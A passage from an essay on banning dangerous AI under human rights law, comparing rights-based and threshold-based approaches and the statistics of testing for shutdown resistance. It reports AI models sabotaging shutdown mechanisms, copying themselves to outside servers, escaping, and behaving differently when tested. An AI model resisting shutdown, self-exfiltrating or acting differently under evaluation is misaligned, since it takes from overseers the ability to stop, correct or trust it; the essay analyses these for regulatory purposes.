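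Listing precursors is a sensible way to make the ban clear. No one can test for superintelligence before it exists, and a test may come too late once it does, but a tester may be able to check for a particular trait. The list also makes the ban precautionary, since it stops companies one step before they build what legislators fear.

Reason's objection concerns how far back that step goes. A drafter in 2023 might have listed the ability to do AI research with little human help, thinking it safely remote. But AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and a ban on that trait would cover tools that thousands of engineers use every day. Such a law would forbid much that has hurt nobody, however clearly it was written. A human rights court would then ask the sponsors to show, for each trait, that it leads towards loss of control often enough to justify forbidding every system that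 has it. A trait such as copying itself to outside servers without permission should pass that test, but general programming skill probably should not.

Sanders defends a ban as urgent, and in a Senate speech in early December he called AI a "national emergency". The phrase has a technical meaning in human rights law, since a state must officially proclaim an emergency before it can suspend freedom of expression under Article 4 of the ICCPR. A senator's speech does not count as a proclamation, but the sponsors do not really need one, because the ordinary limits on expression already allow restrictions that are necessary to protect other people's lives.

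In November Casar described a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. This gives opponents of the original bill a legal argument that one of its own sponsors has identified a less restrictive alternative. Casar could answer that the narrower ban is what Congress might pass, not necessarily what would be enough. To win that argument, the sponsors would have to identify the dangers the narrower ban leaves open, such as a model that helps somebody build a weapon or one that escapes without ever improving itself.

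An American judge would test the bill against the Constitution, not the covenants, but would ask similar questions about vagueness and how closely the restriction fits its purpose.

### Rights, thresholds or both

People who accept that some AI systems should be illegal have three ways to decide which ones. They can rely on rights and reject thresholds, rely on thresholds and leave rights to other laws, or use thresholds to carry out the state's duty to protect life. Two examples show how these approaches differ. In one, a city scores its residents on unpaid fines and political posts, and moves low scorers to the bottom of the housing list. In the other, a company's new model sometimes interferes when engineers try to shut it down.

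| Position | The scoring system | The model that resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Rights instead of thresholds | Ban it | The state must do something, but may choose what |
| Thresholds instead of rights | Leave it alone | Stop it if it crosses the written line |
| Thresholds to carry out the duty to protect life | Ban it, because of privacy, expression and equality | Stop it if it crosses the line, and let courts review the line |

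The Just Security article on AI safety narratives comes close to the first position. That position works well for the city, whose scores punish people for their opinions, so nobody has to count victims or computing operations before forbidding them. For the model, a lawyer can show only that the government must supervise the company. Proponents may reply that this is as it should be, because a model that has harmed nobody should not distract governments from the people on the housing list, though this reply has been weaker since July 2026.

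California's law on frontier models is nearer to the second, although legislators did not mean it to replace human rights law. Neither a scoring system nor the cameras in the square come near a catastrophe threshold. Legislators could add a trigger for scoring systems, such as scoring more than 10,000 people. But passing that number is not what makes the scoring wrong, and a town of 9,000 people would still be free to do it. A written threshold works much better for the model, provided that someone can measure whether the model crosses it.

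It is hard to establish whether a system resists shutdown, because models that resist usually do so only some of the time. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Suppose a regulator tests a newer model 1,000 times and it never resists. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. If customers give the model a million tasks a day and someone tries to interrupt each of them, it could resist up to 3,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the regulator would need about 3 million tests without a failure. The result would still hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, and advanced models can often tell when they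 are being tested.

So someone has to choose an acceptable rate. Human rights law will not set one, but it can require a state to do so, much as it did in the Swiss climate case.

Pollution cases show that people can use human rights law to enforce a numerical limit once one exists. The applicant in *Fadeyeva v Russia* (2005) lived about 450 metres from a huge steelworks in Cherepovets, in northern Russia. The European Court of Human Rights relied on Russia's own maximum limits, set by scientists and officials, instead of working out how much dust was too much. The air near her home had exceeded those limits for years, and the court found that the state had violated her right to private and family life by neither moving her nor reducing the pollution.

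The third position would do the same for AI, and it is the most convincing of the three. Druzin and colleagues' argument is compatible with it because it leaves the choice of rules open. Türk's letter is also compatible, since a state cannot verify capabilities without deciding which results would worry it. A regulator would set the permitted rate of resistance and the tests, and revise both as models change. If it set the rate so high that no model could exceed it, a court could find that the state was not making a proper effort to protect life. A developer's staff could also challenge a ban based on flimsy evidence as unnecessary or disproportionate.

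The scoring system needs no threshold under this approach, and inventing one for consistency would be a mistake. Some rights advocates suspect that governments which talk about thresholds will focus on frontier models and forget the housing list. They have some reason to, since a legislature can pass a law on frontier models and leave social scoring alone. Under the third position, only the state's existing duties on privacy, expression and equality prevent this, and campaigners would still have to enforce those duties separately.

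A second difficulty is that judges would leave each country some freedom to set its own rate. Britain might order a company to stop training a model that Canada allows, and both might be complying with the right to life. Such differences are tolerable for steelworks, because most of the dust falls nearby. But an escaped model could leave the country whose regulator approved it, so governments that want the same rate everywhere will still have to negotiate it.
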